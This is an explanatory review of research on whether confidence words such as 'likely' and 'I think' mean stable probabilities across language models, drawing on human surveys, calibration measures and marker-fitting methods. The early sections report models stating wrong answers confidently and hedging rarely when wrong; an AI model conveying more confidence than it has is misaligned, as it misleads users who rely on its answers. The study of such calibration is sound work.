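# Do Words Like "Likely" Mean the Same Thing Across AI Models, Languages and Further Training?

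## What epistemic markers are, and three senses in which they have a meaning

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as "probably", "I think", "it is possible that" and "certainly". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to use these markers from text that people wrote. A user who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and is told "that is likely fine" has to decide how much to rely on "likely". The decision is easier if the word stands for roughly the same probability each time, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

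A model asked whether the Danube or the Dnieper is longer might answer "I think it is the Danube". "I think" is a hedge, a marker that expresses doubt. "It is definitely the Danube" contains a booster (some papers say "strengthener"), a marker that expresses certainty. "It is very likely the Danube" contains a probability word, which names a degree of likelihood. The groups overlap. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which counts markers in model answers by matching word lists, treats "probably" and "likely" as hedges, along with "might" and "perhaps", although most people would take "probably" and "likely" to mean better than even odds. It also doesn't count a word like "clearly" as a booster when "not" is one of the three words before it, because "not clearly" doesn't express certainty.

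Developers want models to use these words honestly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, says Claude should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Earlier models fell well short of that. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that public models were reluctant to express uncertainty even when they were wrong. When prompts pushed the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It answered incorrectly 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. More hedging would help, but users would still have to guess how much uncertainty a particular hedge indicates.

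### Three things called a marker's meaning

A marker's *reading* is the number, or range of numbers, that a person or model gives when asked what the marker means. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) collected readings from 19 models by putting one expression at a time into a fixed prompt. The prompt defined 0 as an event that will definitely not happen, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as an event that definitely will, and required a single whole number. The researchers specified the direction of the scale because some models had used high numbers for low probabilities in early trials.

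Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people a slightly different question. For 560 model-written answers in seven languages, annotators gave a lower and an upper bound on how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. This can differ from the probability that the answer gives an event. "Rain is very unlikely tomorrow" gives rain a low probability but can still be a confident answer.

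*Marker accuracy* is the share of a model's answers containing a given marker that are correct. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) call it "marker confidence" in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, and they point out that it departs from the usual idea of what a word means. To find it for "fairly certain", they have a model answer a set of questions and calculate the share of answers containing "fairly certain" that are right. They don't ask anyone what the phrase means. Answers with no marker, such as "the Danube" alone, form a separate group with its own accuracy.

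*Marker internal confidence* is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses a marker. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimates it by asking the model the same question several more times. Suppose a model writes "I think the bridge opened in 1932". A judging model checks whether each new response contradicts that sentence. If two out of ten do, the model's confidence in the sentence is 80%. The marker's internal confidence for a task is the average over every sentence in the task that uses "I think". It doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time scores 100%.

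In a hypothetical case, a model says "likely" in 200 answers, and readers take the word to mean a 70% chance of being right. Of the 200 answers, 170 are right, so marker accuracy is 85%. When researchers repeat the questions, the new answers agree with the old ones 92% of the time, which is the marker internal confidence. All three numbers are correct measurements, each of a different sense of "likely". A reader who goes by the 70% underestimates the answers' accuracy by 15 percentage points. If agreement is a fair estimate of the model's confidence, the model is overconfident by 7 points.

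Any of the three can stay the same while another changes. If the model gets harder questions and only 110 of its 200 "likely" answers are right, marker accuracy drops from 85% to 55%. The readers still say 70%, because they judge the word without seeing the scores. Agreement can also stay at 92%, provided the model keeps making the same mistakes. If instead a more cautious group of readers takes "likely" to mean 60%, marker accuracy stays at 85% and agreement at 92%, because the model hasn't changed.

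Internal confidence can also change on its own. Suppose the model has an 85% chance of being right on every question and never makes the same error twice. Two answers to the same question then agree only when both are right, which happens 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72% of the time. If the model instead gets 170 of the questions right on every attempt and the other 30 wrong in the same way each time, its answers agree 100% of the time. In both cases, expected accuracy is 85% and the readers' figure is 70%.

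So a study that finds stable readings does not contradict one that finds unstable marker accuracy. The separation also allows for a possibility Liu and Cohan raise, that a model might use "perhaps" when its own confidence is high. This would mislead an ordinary reader, but if the model did it every time, the word would still be informative to anyone who knew the pattern.

### Order, level and spread

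"Stable" needs the same care as "meaning". The *order* of a set of markers is their ranking from least to most confident. The *level* of a marker is the number it stands for. Its *spread* is how widely readings of it vary. Here are invented accuracies for one model on two kinds of question:

| Marker | Accuracy on general trivia | Accuracy on tax law |
|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | 50% | 31% |
| "likely" | 74% | 52% |
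| "almost certainly" | 93% | 76% |

The order is the same in both columns, but every level falls by 17 to 22 points. The order is enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check first. But someone who acts on any answer with at least a 70% chance of being right, and who learned from the trivia that "likely" meets that threshold, will act on tax advice that is wrong about half the time.

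Real measurements show the same split between order and level. Petridis and colleagues report that their models preserved the human ranking of eleven expressions, yet the models' average reading of "possible" was about 51, against about 37 in human surveys. That is about the same as "even chance", so a large enough shift in level begins to affect the order. Liu and colleagues score the two separately. They measure order by the rank correlation between datasets, and level by how much a single marker's accuracy varies from one dataset to another.

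An average can hide how much readers disagree. The average for "likely" is 70% if ten readers all put it at 70%, but also if five say 50% and five say 90%. To preserve the spread, Terranova and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the lower and upper bounds that their annotators gave for each expression. A Beta distribution is a curve over the scale from 0 to 1, with two parameters that control where it is centred and how wide it is. In English, the gap between an annotator's lower and upper bounds averaged about 23 points. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also represents hedges as Beta distributions, but its curves come from a group of language models instead of human annotators. A Beta curve cannot have two humps in the middle of the scale, so it would show the five readers at 50% and the five at 90% as one broad group.

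### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration means that a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard definition, that a model is calibrated if a share *p* of the answers to which it assigns confidence *p* is correct. For example, 45 of a hundred answers given at 45% confidence should be right.

The usual score for departures from this is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and average the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

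ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Readers put the 200 "likely" answers from the earlier example at 70%, and 85% of them were right. Suppose there are also 100 answers that say "almost certainly", which readers put at 95%, and 89% of them were right. The gaps are 15 points and 6 points, so the error is (200/300) × 15 + (100/300) × 6 = 12 points, which papers usually write as 0.12. The vertical bars in the formula stop the gaps from partly cancelling. The "likely" answers were right more often than readers expected and the "almost certainly" answers less often, so without the bars the error would come out as 8 points.

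The result depends on which number is used as the confidence. The example used readings. With the 92% agreement figure for "likely" instead, the gap in that bin shrinks to 7 points and the model goes from underconfident to overconfident, even though its answers are the same. A claim that a model's hedges are "well calibrated" is therefore hard to assess without knowing whose confidence was used. Terranova and colleagues compared several such signals, including the models' internal probabilities, the percentages they stated and the hedges they wrote, and concluded that internal, verbalised and perceived confidence do not align.

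A marker can have a low calibration error without being useful. If a model is right on 70% of questions and attaches "likely" to every answer, its calibration error is zero for readers who take the word to mean 70%, but the word doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For this reason Terranova and colleagues also report a measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a correct answer carries higher confidence than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

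### Base models, instruction tuning and fine-tuning

A base model is one trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to follow instructions, and most chatbot users are using one. Fine-tuning is any further training of a trained model. The model can learn from examples, by imitating sample answers, or from rewards, by producing answers and having the high-scoring ones reinforced. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores usually come from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers.

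The stage of training affects what researchers can study. Liu and colleagues tried some base models and found that they produced far fewer epistemic markers than instruction-tuned models on the same questions, so they ran their experiments only on instruction-tuned models. Liu and Cohan also worked with models that had been through RLHF, and they leave open whether training on examples and training by reward affect markers differently. There is therefore little evidence about how base models use hedges, which makes it harder to argue that a hedge got its meaning from the original training text.

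### Four views and four questions

One view is that probability words have a shared meaning that models inherit from human writing, and the human-like ranking that Petridis and colleagues found supports this. A second view is that each model has its own usage, which researchers can measure and translate. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by fitting a value for each marker to a model's record of right and wrong answers. A third view is that ordinary usage is too loose, so the meaning has to come from a published scale. Ulmer and colleagues note that such scales already exist in medicine and intelligence analysis. The most sceptical view is that these words don't stand for a probability at all, because they depend too much on who is speaking, to whom and about what.

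Four questions divide these views:

- Do different models read the same word as the same number? The shared-meaning view needs them to, at least roughly. The own-usage view can live with large differences, since each model gets its own translation.
- Does one model's hedge signal the same confidence from one task to the next? Here the own-usage view is the exposed one, because a translation worked out on trivia is of little use if it fails on tax law. The sceptics expect it to fail.
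- Does the meaning survive a change of language? If models inherit their markers from human text, a marker in Japanese should carry the value that Japanese speakers give it, which may differ from that of its English dictionary equivalent. A published scale would need a version in each language that readers there take the same way.
- Does further training change what a hedge means? Training that rewards confident-sounding answers could shift a meaning that the model inherited, and it could put a translation table out of date with the next release.

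## The view that probability words have a shared meaning that models inherit

The argument for a shared meaning starts with surveys of people. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked groups of English speakers what "likely" means as a percentage, and the groups' averages have been similar. Language models learn to predict text written by people like these, which they can't do well without learning how the words are used. For example, a forecast that calls rain "very unlikely" tends to come before sentences about picnics, and one that calls it "almost certain" tends to come before sentences about cancellations. Some writers also put the number next to the word. A model trained on enough of this text should end up with roughly the same scale as its writers, without anyone deliberately teaching it.

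If this view is right, users can interpret "likely" from a chatbot as they would from a colleague. Researchers have studied whether people share a meaning for such words for more than half a century, but there is much less evidence that models inherit that meaning.

### What the surveys found

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected probability estimates from 188 people for 41 words and phrases. "Likely" averaged 72%, "quite likely" 79% and "quite unlikely" 11%. The last two are not symmetric, since the mirror image of 79% is 21%.

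Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, studied 18 expressions and also found that the positive ones were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for phrases built on "chance". They asked people for the best single number for each expression, the range of numbers that suited it, and the expressions that suited a given percentage. The three methods gave very similar results, and expressions with "likely" were interchangeable with those using "probable".

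The main support for a common scale comes from Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990). They tabulated the average values people gave to 52 expressions across 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies used different instructions and question formats, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. Other studies they reviewed showed that meanings stayed stable over 20 years. They also noticed that a modifier such as "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, a regularity that would be surprising if everyone made up their own meanings. For example, if "likely" is 70%, which is 30 points from 100%, "very likely" should be 15 points away, at 85%.

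In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) meta-analysed 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. The studies had between 11 and 683 participants, with a median sample size of 70. The meta-analysis included the 35 expressions that at least four studies had tested. The average probability people assigned ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with the other expressions spread fairly evenly between them.

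Duan and colleagues combined that meta-analysis with Lichtenstein and Newman's survey and two other studies to make a lookup table of human values. These are their figures for eight common words, with the number of studies that Vogel and colleagues had for each:

| Word | Pooled average | Studies in the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 7 |
| "very likely" | 85% | 8 |
| "probable" | 68% | 19 |
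| "likely" | 66% | 18 |
| "perhaps" | 48% | 4 |
| "possible" | 46% | 22 |
| "unlikely" | 20% | 14 |
| "very unlikely" | 12% | 10 |

The halving rule predicts 83% for "very likely" and 10% for "very unlikely", each within about two points of the pooled figure. But the table is rougher than it looks, because it counts Lichtenstein and Newman's survey twice (the meta-analysis already includes it) and lists "reasonably possible" at 50%, while the meta-analysis has 62%.

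The agreement between surveys also has limits. For 29 of the 35 expressions, Vogel and colleagues found that the studies' averages differed by more than chance would explain. The six exceptions, such as "remote" and "reasonably certain", are weak evidence of agreement, because most come from only four studies, enough to detect only large differences. "Quite unlikely", for example, came out at 11% in the 1967 survey and about 25% in the pooled table, a gap that may partly arise because "quite" can mean either "very" or "fairly".

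*How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, 1986) found that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions about a patient's symptoms. The average values for seven of those expressions fell in the same order as in an earlier study, but the values themselves differed.

The surveys are strong evidence that people rank probability words in the same order, and that they agree on the probability most words express to within perhaps ten points. But the surveys covered a particular kind of reader. Eleven of the 21 studies in the meta-analysis used students and only one asked patients, while the people who wrote the text that models learn from are a much broader group.

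### A word as a curve

"Likely" is hard to define with a single number. Someone who says it means 70% would probably also accept the word for 65% or 75%, and would reject it for 10%. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, described this with a *membership function*, which scores how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely), with partial fits in between.

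Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, measured such curves for 20 graduate students without showing them any numbers. Students saw spinners on a computer screen, each a disc of yellow and red whose yellow share was the probability of landing on yellow. In one task, they moved an arrow along a line to show how well a phrase described that probability. In another, they saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one the phrase described better, going further the bigger the difference. The researchers averaged each spinner's results over all its pairings and rescaled them so that the best-fitting spinner scored 1.

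For "likely", the spinners stood at 50%, 59%, 68%, 77%, 86% and 95%. Here are invented curves for two people at those six points:

| Probability | Fit for Ana | Fit for Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| 59% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 68% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 77% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 86% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Ana's score of 0.8 at 68% means she thinks "likely" describes a 68% chance quite well. The scores are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. Ana thinks the word fits best at 77% and that 95% is too high for it, perhaps because she would call that "almost certain". Ben thinks the word fits better as the probability rises.

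Both shapes are common. Rapoport and colleagues had 40 curves for "likely" and "probable" together, two for each student. Seventeen kept rising to the top of the range, like Ben's, and 20 peaked somewhere inside it, like Ana's. People therefore differ on whether "likely" means "at least this probable" or "about this probable", as well as on where to put its centre.

A survey that asks for one number can't separate these two uses. If Ana and Ben each name the probability that fits best, they answer 77% and 95%. If they name the middle of their curves, weighting each probability by its fit, they answer about 75% and 83%. The gap between their answers falls from 18 points to 8, although neither has changed their mind about the word.

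The measured width of a curve also depends on the method. In about half of the 100 comparisons that Rapoport and colleagues made, the curve from rating one spinner at a time lay above the curve from comparing two, which makes the word look vaguer. It lay below in about one in nine. The two curves nearly always had the same shape.

### Agreement on average, disagreement between readers

The main objection to the shared-meaning view is that averages can stay steady while individual readers disagree widely. Suppose individual readings of "likely" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 188 readings then has a standard error of 15/√188, or about 1.1 points, so two surveys of that size would produce nearly the same average. Two readers picked at random would still differ by about 17 points on average. Repeating the survey every decade would show that the population's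 average is stable, but not whether one reader understands another.

The actual disagreement is at least that large. Vogel and colleagues cite individual estimates for "likely" ranging from 50% to 95%. In a 1982 survey by the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom, which Duan and colleagues used for their table, a quarter of the answers for "likely" were 55% or lower and a quarter were 85% or higher.

Carelessness doesn't explain why people read probability phrases differently. If people answered more or less at random, each person's readings would vary as much from day to day as they do from person to person. *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1985), which was among the first studies to separate the two kinds of variation, found that individuals were fairly consistent but differed widely from one another. Rapoport and colleagues got the same result with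 curves. When their students repeated the tasks a day or two later, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.86 on average, but the curves for a given phrase differed substantially from student to student.

The order of the words is again the exception. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, had 20 people compare seven words, from "impossible" to "certain", two at a time. Each person's ranking correlated at about 0.91 with their ranking in a second session, on average nine days later. The correlation between different people's rankings was lower but still high, at about 0.8.

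People's probability words overlap less when they choose the words themselves. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, report that 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities. Phrases that held the same rank in different people's vocabularies tended to mean about the same thing, as when "doubtful" is one person's third-lowest phrase and "not very likely" is another's. This gives the shared-meaning view only limited support, because it suggests that the way to understand a speaker is to learn that speaker's own set of words, which is closer to the view that every model has its own usage.

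Defenders of a shared meaning can reply that a writer with many readers only needs the average interpretation to be right. Suppose a weather service has 70% in mind and tells 10,000 people that rain is "likely". Some will take this to mean 50% and others 90%, but if the average is 70%, about the right number of people may carry umbrellas. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, average individual membership functions into a group function and use it to set the boundary between "likely" and "very likely". Similarly, in medicine, a systematic review, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, identifies five terms that patients and professionals interpret reliably enough for a standard scale.

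Rapoport and colleagues call it "meaningless" to average membership functions from different people, and the table above gives a reason to agree. The average of Ana's and Ben's curves is level between 77% and 86% and never reaches 1, so it implies that no probability is a perfect example of "likely", although Ana and Ben each have one. This may not matter much for drawing a boundary between two words, but the average does not correctly describe what either reader understands by "likely".

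The reply therefore works for crowds but does little for a patient deciding about an operation. A chatbot has many users, but each usually reads its answer and acts on it alone. Many would also rather have a number. In a survey of over 400 people that Jaffe-Katz and colleagues describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers.

Developers have still adopted the averages. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used the meta-analysis to decide which hedge a model should attach to each level of confidence. They assigned "likely" to confidence from 55% to 70%, "quite likely" to 70% to 80% and "very likely" to 80% to 90%. Lichtenstein and Newman's respondents gave "likely" an average of 72%, which falls in the "quite likely" band.

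### The two readings of "possible"

"Possible" fits the shared-meaning view worst. More studies in the meta-analysis tested it than any other expression, so the poor fit isn't due to a lack of data. Mosteller and Youtz found modest variation in general but singled out "possible" as the exception, because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis and colleagues describe a split, with one group of respondents placing it near zero and another near 50%.

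"It's possible that the lump is cancer" can mean only that nobody has ruled cancer out, which is true even if the probability is 2%. It can also mean that cancer is a serious possibility, perhaps as likely as not. If a doctor means the first and a patient hears the second, they have misunderstood each other even though neither has misused the word.

An average is a poor summary of such a split. If 30 out of 100 readers say 5% and the other 70 say 50%, the average is 36.5%, which no reader gave. That is close to the human average of about 37% that Petridis and colleagues use as their benchmark. If 10 readers say 5% and 90 say 50%, the average rises to 45.5%, close to the 46% in the pooled table. These mixes are invented, but they show how the averages for "possible" in two surveys could differ by nine points even if each kind of reader gave the same answer in both.

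The spinner experiment provides little evidence about the low reading of "possible". Rapoport and colleagues used spinners from 32% to 77% for that word, so someone for whom it fits best at 5% never saw a good example of it. Even within that range, the curves varied in shape. Of the 40 curves, 22 had a single peak, 6 rose, 3 fell and 9 followed no recognisable pattern.

A model that learns a word like this well should inherit both uses, since its training text contains both and a reader can usually tell from the sentence which one the writer meant. It would then have no good answer when a researcher asks for one number without a sentence. The models' average of about 51% in the same comparison almost exactly matches one of the two groups of people, even though it differs from the average across everyone. That overall average is the wrong target for this word because it falls between the groups,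 and a model that matched it would agree with hardly anyone.

### From text to model

The claim that models inherit the meanings human writers share needs its own evidence, and some of it comes from training text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted hedges (expressions of uncertainty) and boosters (expressions of certainty) in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. In the part that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, at 436 per million words against 222. Boosters were less common in answers, at 104 per million words against 280 in questions.

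Two phrases account for most of these totals, and separating them out changes the result. The figures are uses per million words:

| Phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| All other hedges counted | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| All other boosters counted | 34.4 | 34.7 |

Hedges are still linked to answers when "I think" is excluded, but boosters are no longer linked to questions when "I know" is excluded, and "it must be" is more common in answers. In a question, "I know" probably often introduces something the asker already understands, as in "I know how to sort a list, but...", rather than expressing confidence in an answer. So the counts are good evidence that people who answer questions hedge a lot, but weak evidence that boosters are mainly used by people who don't know the answer.

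Politeness may explain some of the hedging. In a sample of posts the researchers read, answerers used "I think" to soften an instruction or correction, as in "I think you meant to write...". Askers used "I'm sure" to play down their own problem, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Even "100%" expressed complete certainty in only 3 of 100 examples, while 22 expressed doubt, mostly in the form "I'm not 100% sure".

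Zhou and colleagues also tested whether such habits affect models. They began the answer to each trivia question with one of about fifty phrases and had the model finish it. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 47% of the time after a hedge such as "maybe it's" and 40% after a booster such as "I'm certain it's". If the model had learned that "I'm certain" goes with correct answers, it should have been right more often after boosters.

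Much of the gap came from phrases such as "We realize it's", which hardly anyone would write before a trivia answer. The researchers also tested other models on one of the four sets. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which was right 82% of the time after a hedge and 79% after a booster. The experiment is evidence that early models associated confident phrases with something other than correctness, but it isn't strong evidence about current models.

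The Stack Exchange counts also leave out "likely", "probably" and "possible", the words that matter most to the shared-meaning view. People use "I think" for many social purposes and "likely" for fewer, so models may learn the meanings of probability words from text more accurately than they learn the meaning of "I think".

Even if probability words have a shared meaning, a model could learn that meaning without learning to match the words to its own confidence. Its training text is full of evidence about what readers take "likely" to mean. But when the model itself should say "likely" depends on how sure it is, and the people who wrote the text had no information about that.

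Polite hedging is one way this can go wrong. If people on a programming site put "I think" in front of 60% of their answers out of courtesy, however sure they are, a model that copies them will do the same. If the model is right 80% of the time overall, it will be right about 80% of the time with or without the phrase, so users learn nothing about an answer's accuracy from seeing it.

Sincere writers can also lead a model to misuse probability words. Suppose a pharmacist writes that the maximum dose of a drug is "definitely" 500 mg, because she has just looked it up. A model trained on her text learns to use "definitely" when stating this dose. Even if it gets the dose right only 60% of the time, it may write "definitely" every time, because it has copied her word without the check that justified it.

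Hedges that models copy from people can still be useful, though. People hedge more on hard questions, and many of these are also hard for models, so copied hedges will tend to appear in the answers that need them. The copied wording will mislead when a question is not equally hard for both, as with an obscure fact that a few specialists state with confidence.

The inheritance argument gives good reason to expect models to interpret probability words as people do, but much less reason to expect the answers a model calls "likely" to be right as often as readers assume. Evidence of human-like interpretation therefore can't settle whether models share the human meaning of these words.

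A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested the second kind of learning directly. They gave GPT-3 about fifty worked examples in which a hedge followed the answer whenever the model's own probability for the correct answer was below 50%. On 100 new questions, the model was right 74% of the time when it added a hedge and 83% when it didn't. When the examples instead added a booster to high-probability answers, the model was right 80% of the time with the booster and 79% without it. After this direct instruction, GPT-3's hedges gave a little information about whether its answer was right, but its boosters gave almost none.

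## The view that each model has its own usage, which can be measured and translated

A model's confidence words can be useful even if the model doesn't use them as people do. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" in 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and "definitely" in another 100, of which 60 are right. Readers who go by the ordinary meanings will put more trust in the less reliable answers. But if this pattern holds, a two-line table can correct for it by translating "perhaps" as 90% and "definitely" as 60%. The table raises the AUROC, the chance that a right answer is ranked above a wrong one (counting ties as half), from 0.30 to 0.70.

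On this view, a model has to use these words consistently, but not in the same way people do. How it picked up its habits doesn't matter either. If it copied a polite "I think" that is unrelated to its accuracy, the phrase will have the same value in the table as a bare answer, and readers will know to ignore it.

### Translating between people

Psychologists tried this with people first. In *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, Karelitz and Budescu (2004) converted one person's probability words into another's, which significantly reduced communication errors in all the cases they studied. Their earlier paper, *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Budescu and Karelitz, 2003), describes the procedure and gives figures from four experiments with 128 students.

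Most students first chose 5 to 11 phrases that they regularly used and that together covered the whole scale. They then rated how well each phrase fitted each of eleven probabilities from 0% to 100%, which produced a membership function for each phrase, like Ana's and Ben's curves for "likely". Finally, they looked at partly shaded circular targets and judged, sometimes in words and sometimes in numbers, how likely a dart aimed at the centre was to hit the shaded area.

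To translate a forecaster's phrase, the researchers looked for the listener's phrase with the most similar curve. One rule compares where the curves peak. If the forecaster's curve for "good chance" peaks at 70%, and the listener's curves for "probable" and "very likely" peak at 65% and 90%, this rule translates "good chance" as "probable". Another rule adds up the gaps between two curves along the whole scale, so their widths also affect the match. The two rules worked about equally well.

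The researchers then checked whether the converted phrase was the one the listener had chosen for the same target. Without conversion, two people used the same phrase 4% to 6% of the time. Conversion raised this to between 19% and 35%, depending on the experiment and the rule. When both people used numbers, they gave the same number 29% to 40% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how much conversion improves understanding. "Probable" and "likely" count as a disagreement in the unconverted figures, although most listeners would take them to mean much the same. After conversion, both phrases come from the listener's short list, so some pairs will match by chance. Chance matches are less common with numbers, because the students had 21 to choose from.

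The experiments show that individual students used their phrases consistently enough for someone else to translate them. A student's curve for a phrase typically peaked within about 10 points of the average number that student gave to the same targets.

However, converting a speaker's words into the listener's usage doesn't show whether the speaker is right. Budescu and Karelitz give the example of anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who read the same new study of second-hand smoke. The two groups would still disagree about the danger even if their words were translated perfectly. A chatbot user mostly wants to know whether the answer is right, so a translation table for models needs a different kind of evidence.

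### Fitting a table to right and wrong answers

Duan and colleagues use the model's record of right and wrong answers. Their method, VOCAL, starts from their table of human values for 115 markers, which they built by converting ranges and seven-point ratings to a common scale from 0 to 1. They then prompt the model to work some markers from a list into a conversational answer, list the ones it used, and state its final answer separately. Because the model used these markers on request, the resulting values may not fit the hedges it writes unprompted.

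When an answer contains several markers, VOCAL averages their values, as people tend to do when they hear several probability words in one statement. Answering one medical exam question, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it was "fairly confident" and that its diagnosis was "most likely" the cause. The human table gives these markers 0.76 and 0.85, for an average of 0.805. The diagnosis was wrong, and the model gave three different diagnoses in five more attempts. The question asked for "the most likely underlying cause", so the model may simply have copied "most likely" from it.

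Even so, the human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4o's markers did better than two standard measures of uncertainty: predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities the model gives to its words, and semantic entropy, which uses how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. The human values failed for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 and more confident wording tended to go with wrong answers.

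VOCAL then replaces the human values with fitted ones. For each answer, it calculates a cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[z log c + (1 − z) log(1 − c)]

Here c is the average value of the answer's markers, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A high c makes the loss small for a right answer and large for a wrong one. The method searches for the marker values that minimize the average loss on 300 training questions from each dataset.

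Suppose "fairly sure" appears alone in 100 answers and 82 of them are right. If c is the probability assigned to the phrase, the total loss is −82 log c − 18 log(1 − c). Its slope is −82/c + 18/(1 − c), which is zero at c = 0.82. The fitted value is the marker's accuracy, so the method works only if that accuracy carries over to new questions.

When markers appear together, their fitted values can be far from the accuracy of the answers containing them. Suppose "likely" appears alone in 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and with "I think" in another 100, of which 60 are right. The first group gives "likely" a value of 0.80. For the two markers to average 0.60 in the second group, "I think" has to be 0.40, although 60% of the answers containing it are right. If only 30 of those answers were right, "I think" would need a value of −0.20. Probabilities can't be negative, so the best available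 value would be 0. An entry of 0 in a fitted table therefore doesn't have to mean that every answer with the marker was wrong.

Many markers appear only a few times in 300 answers, so VOCAL also pulls similar markers towards each other. It does this by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = γ Σ W_ij (c_i − c_j)²

W_ij is the similarity between markers i and j, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The similarity is the number of three-unit sequences the two markers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The units are presumably letters, since many markers are single words.

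Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, though. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four sequences out of six, for a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty therefore pulls "likely" towards "unlikely" but not towards "probable". At the setting that worked best, a γ of 0.005, the penalty is weak enough for plenty of data to outweigh it, but the rare markers it is meant to help have little data.

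### What the fitted values gained

The fitted values did better than the human ones across the models and datasets tested. For GPT-4o's maths answers, AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. Reversing the human ranking would have given 0.59, so most of this gain could have come from learning that confidently worded answers were less likely to be correct.

Duan and colleagues also compared VOCAL with two measures that use the probabilities the model gave to the words in a single answer. VOCAL did best in five of six comparisons, with AUROC between 0.57 and 0.72. It did about as well as methods that make the model answer five times, although several of those did better on trivia.

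The individual values are harder to trust. These are some of the ones fitted to GPT-4o's science answers:

| Marker | Human value | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The values in the full table of 23 phrases do not appear to be simple accuracies. If they were, the 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote the word, which is hard to believe. Eight phrases share exactly the same value, including "very likely" but also "because" and "typically", which convey little about confidence. "Pretty sure" is at 1.00, but "I'm pretty sure" is at 0.74. All 23 values are also whole multiples of 1/31, which would be a strange coincidence for accuracies calculated from different numbers of answers. The researchers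 may have rescaled the values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If so, the 0 for "likely" means only that it tied for the lowest value.

Rescaling wouldn't affect the AUROC results, which depend only on the order of the answers' scores. But it would make the table a poor guide to what any one word means when GPT-4o uses it, including the "very likely" in the paper's title.

### Learning the values without an answer key

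Researchers can also measure a model's usage without knowing which of its answers are right. In *IDEA*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a model with a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, under many combinations of factors like income and credit history. For each combination, the model picks one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers then have to work out both how much each factor matters and what number each phrase stands for.

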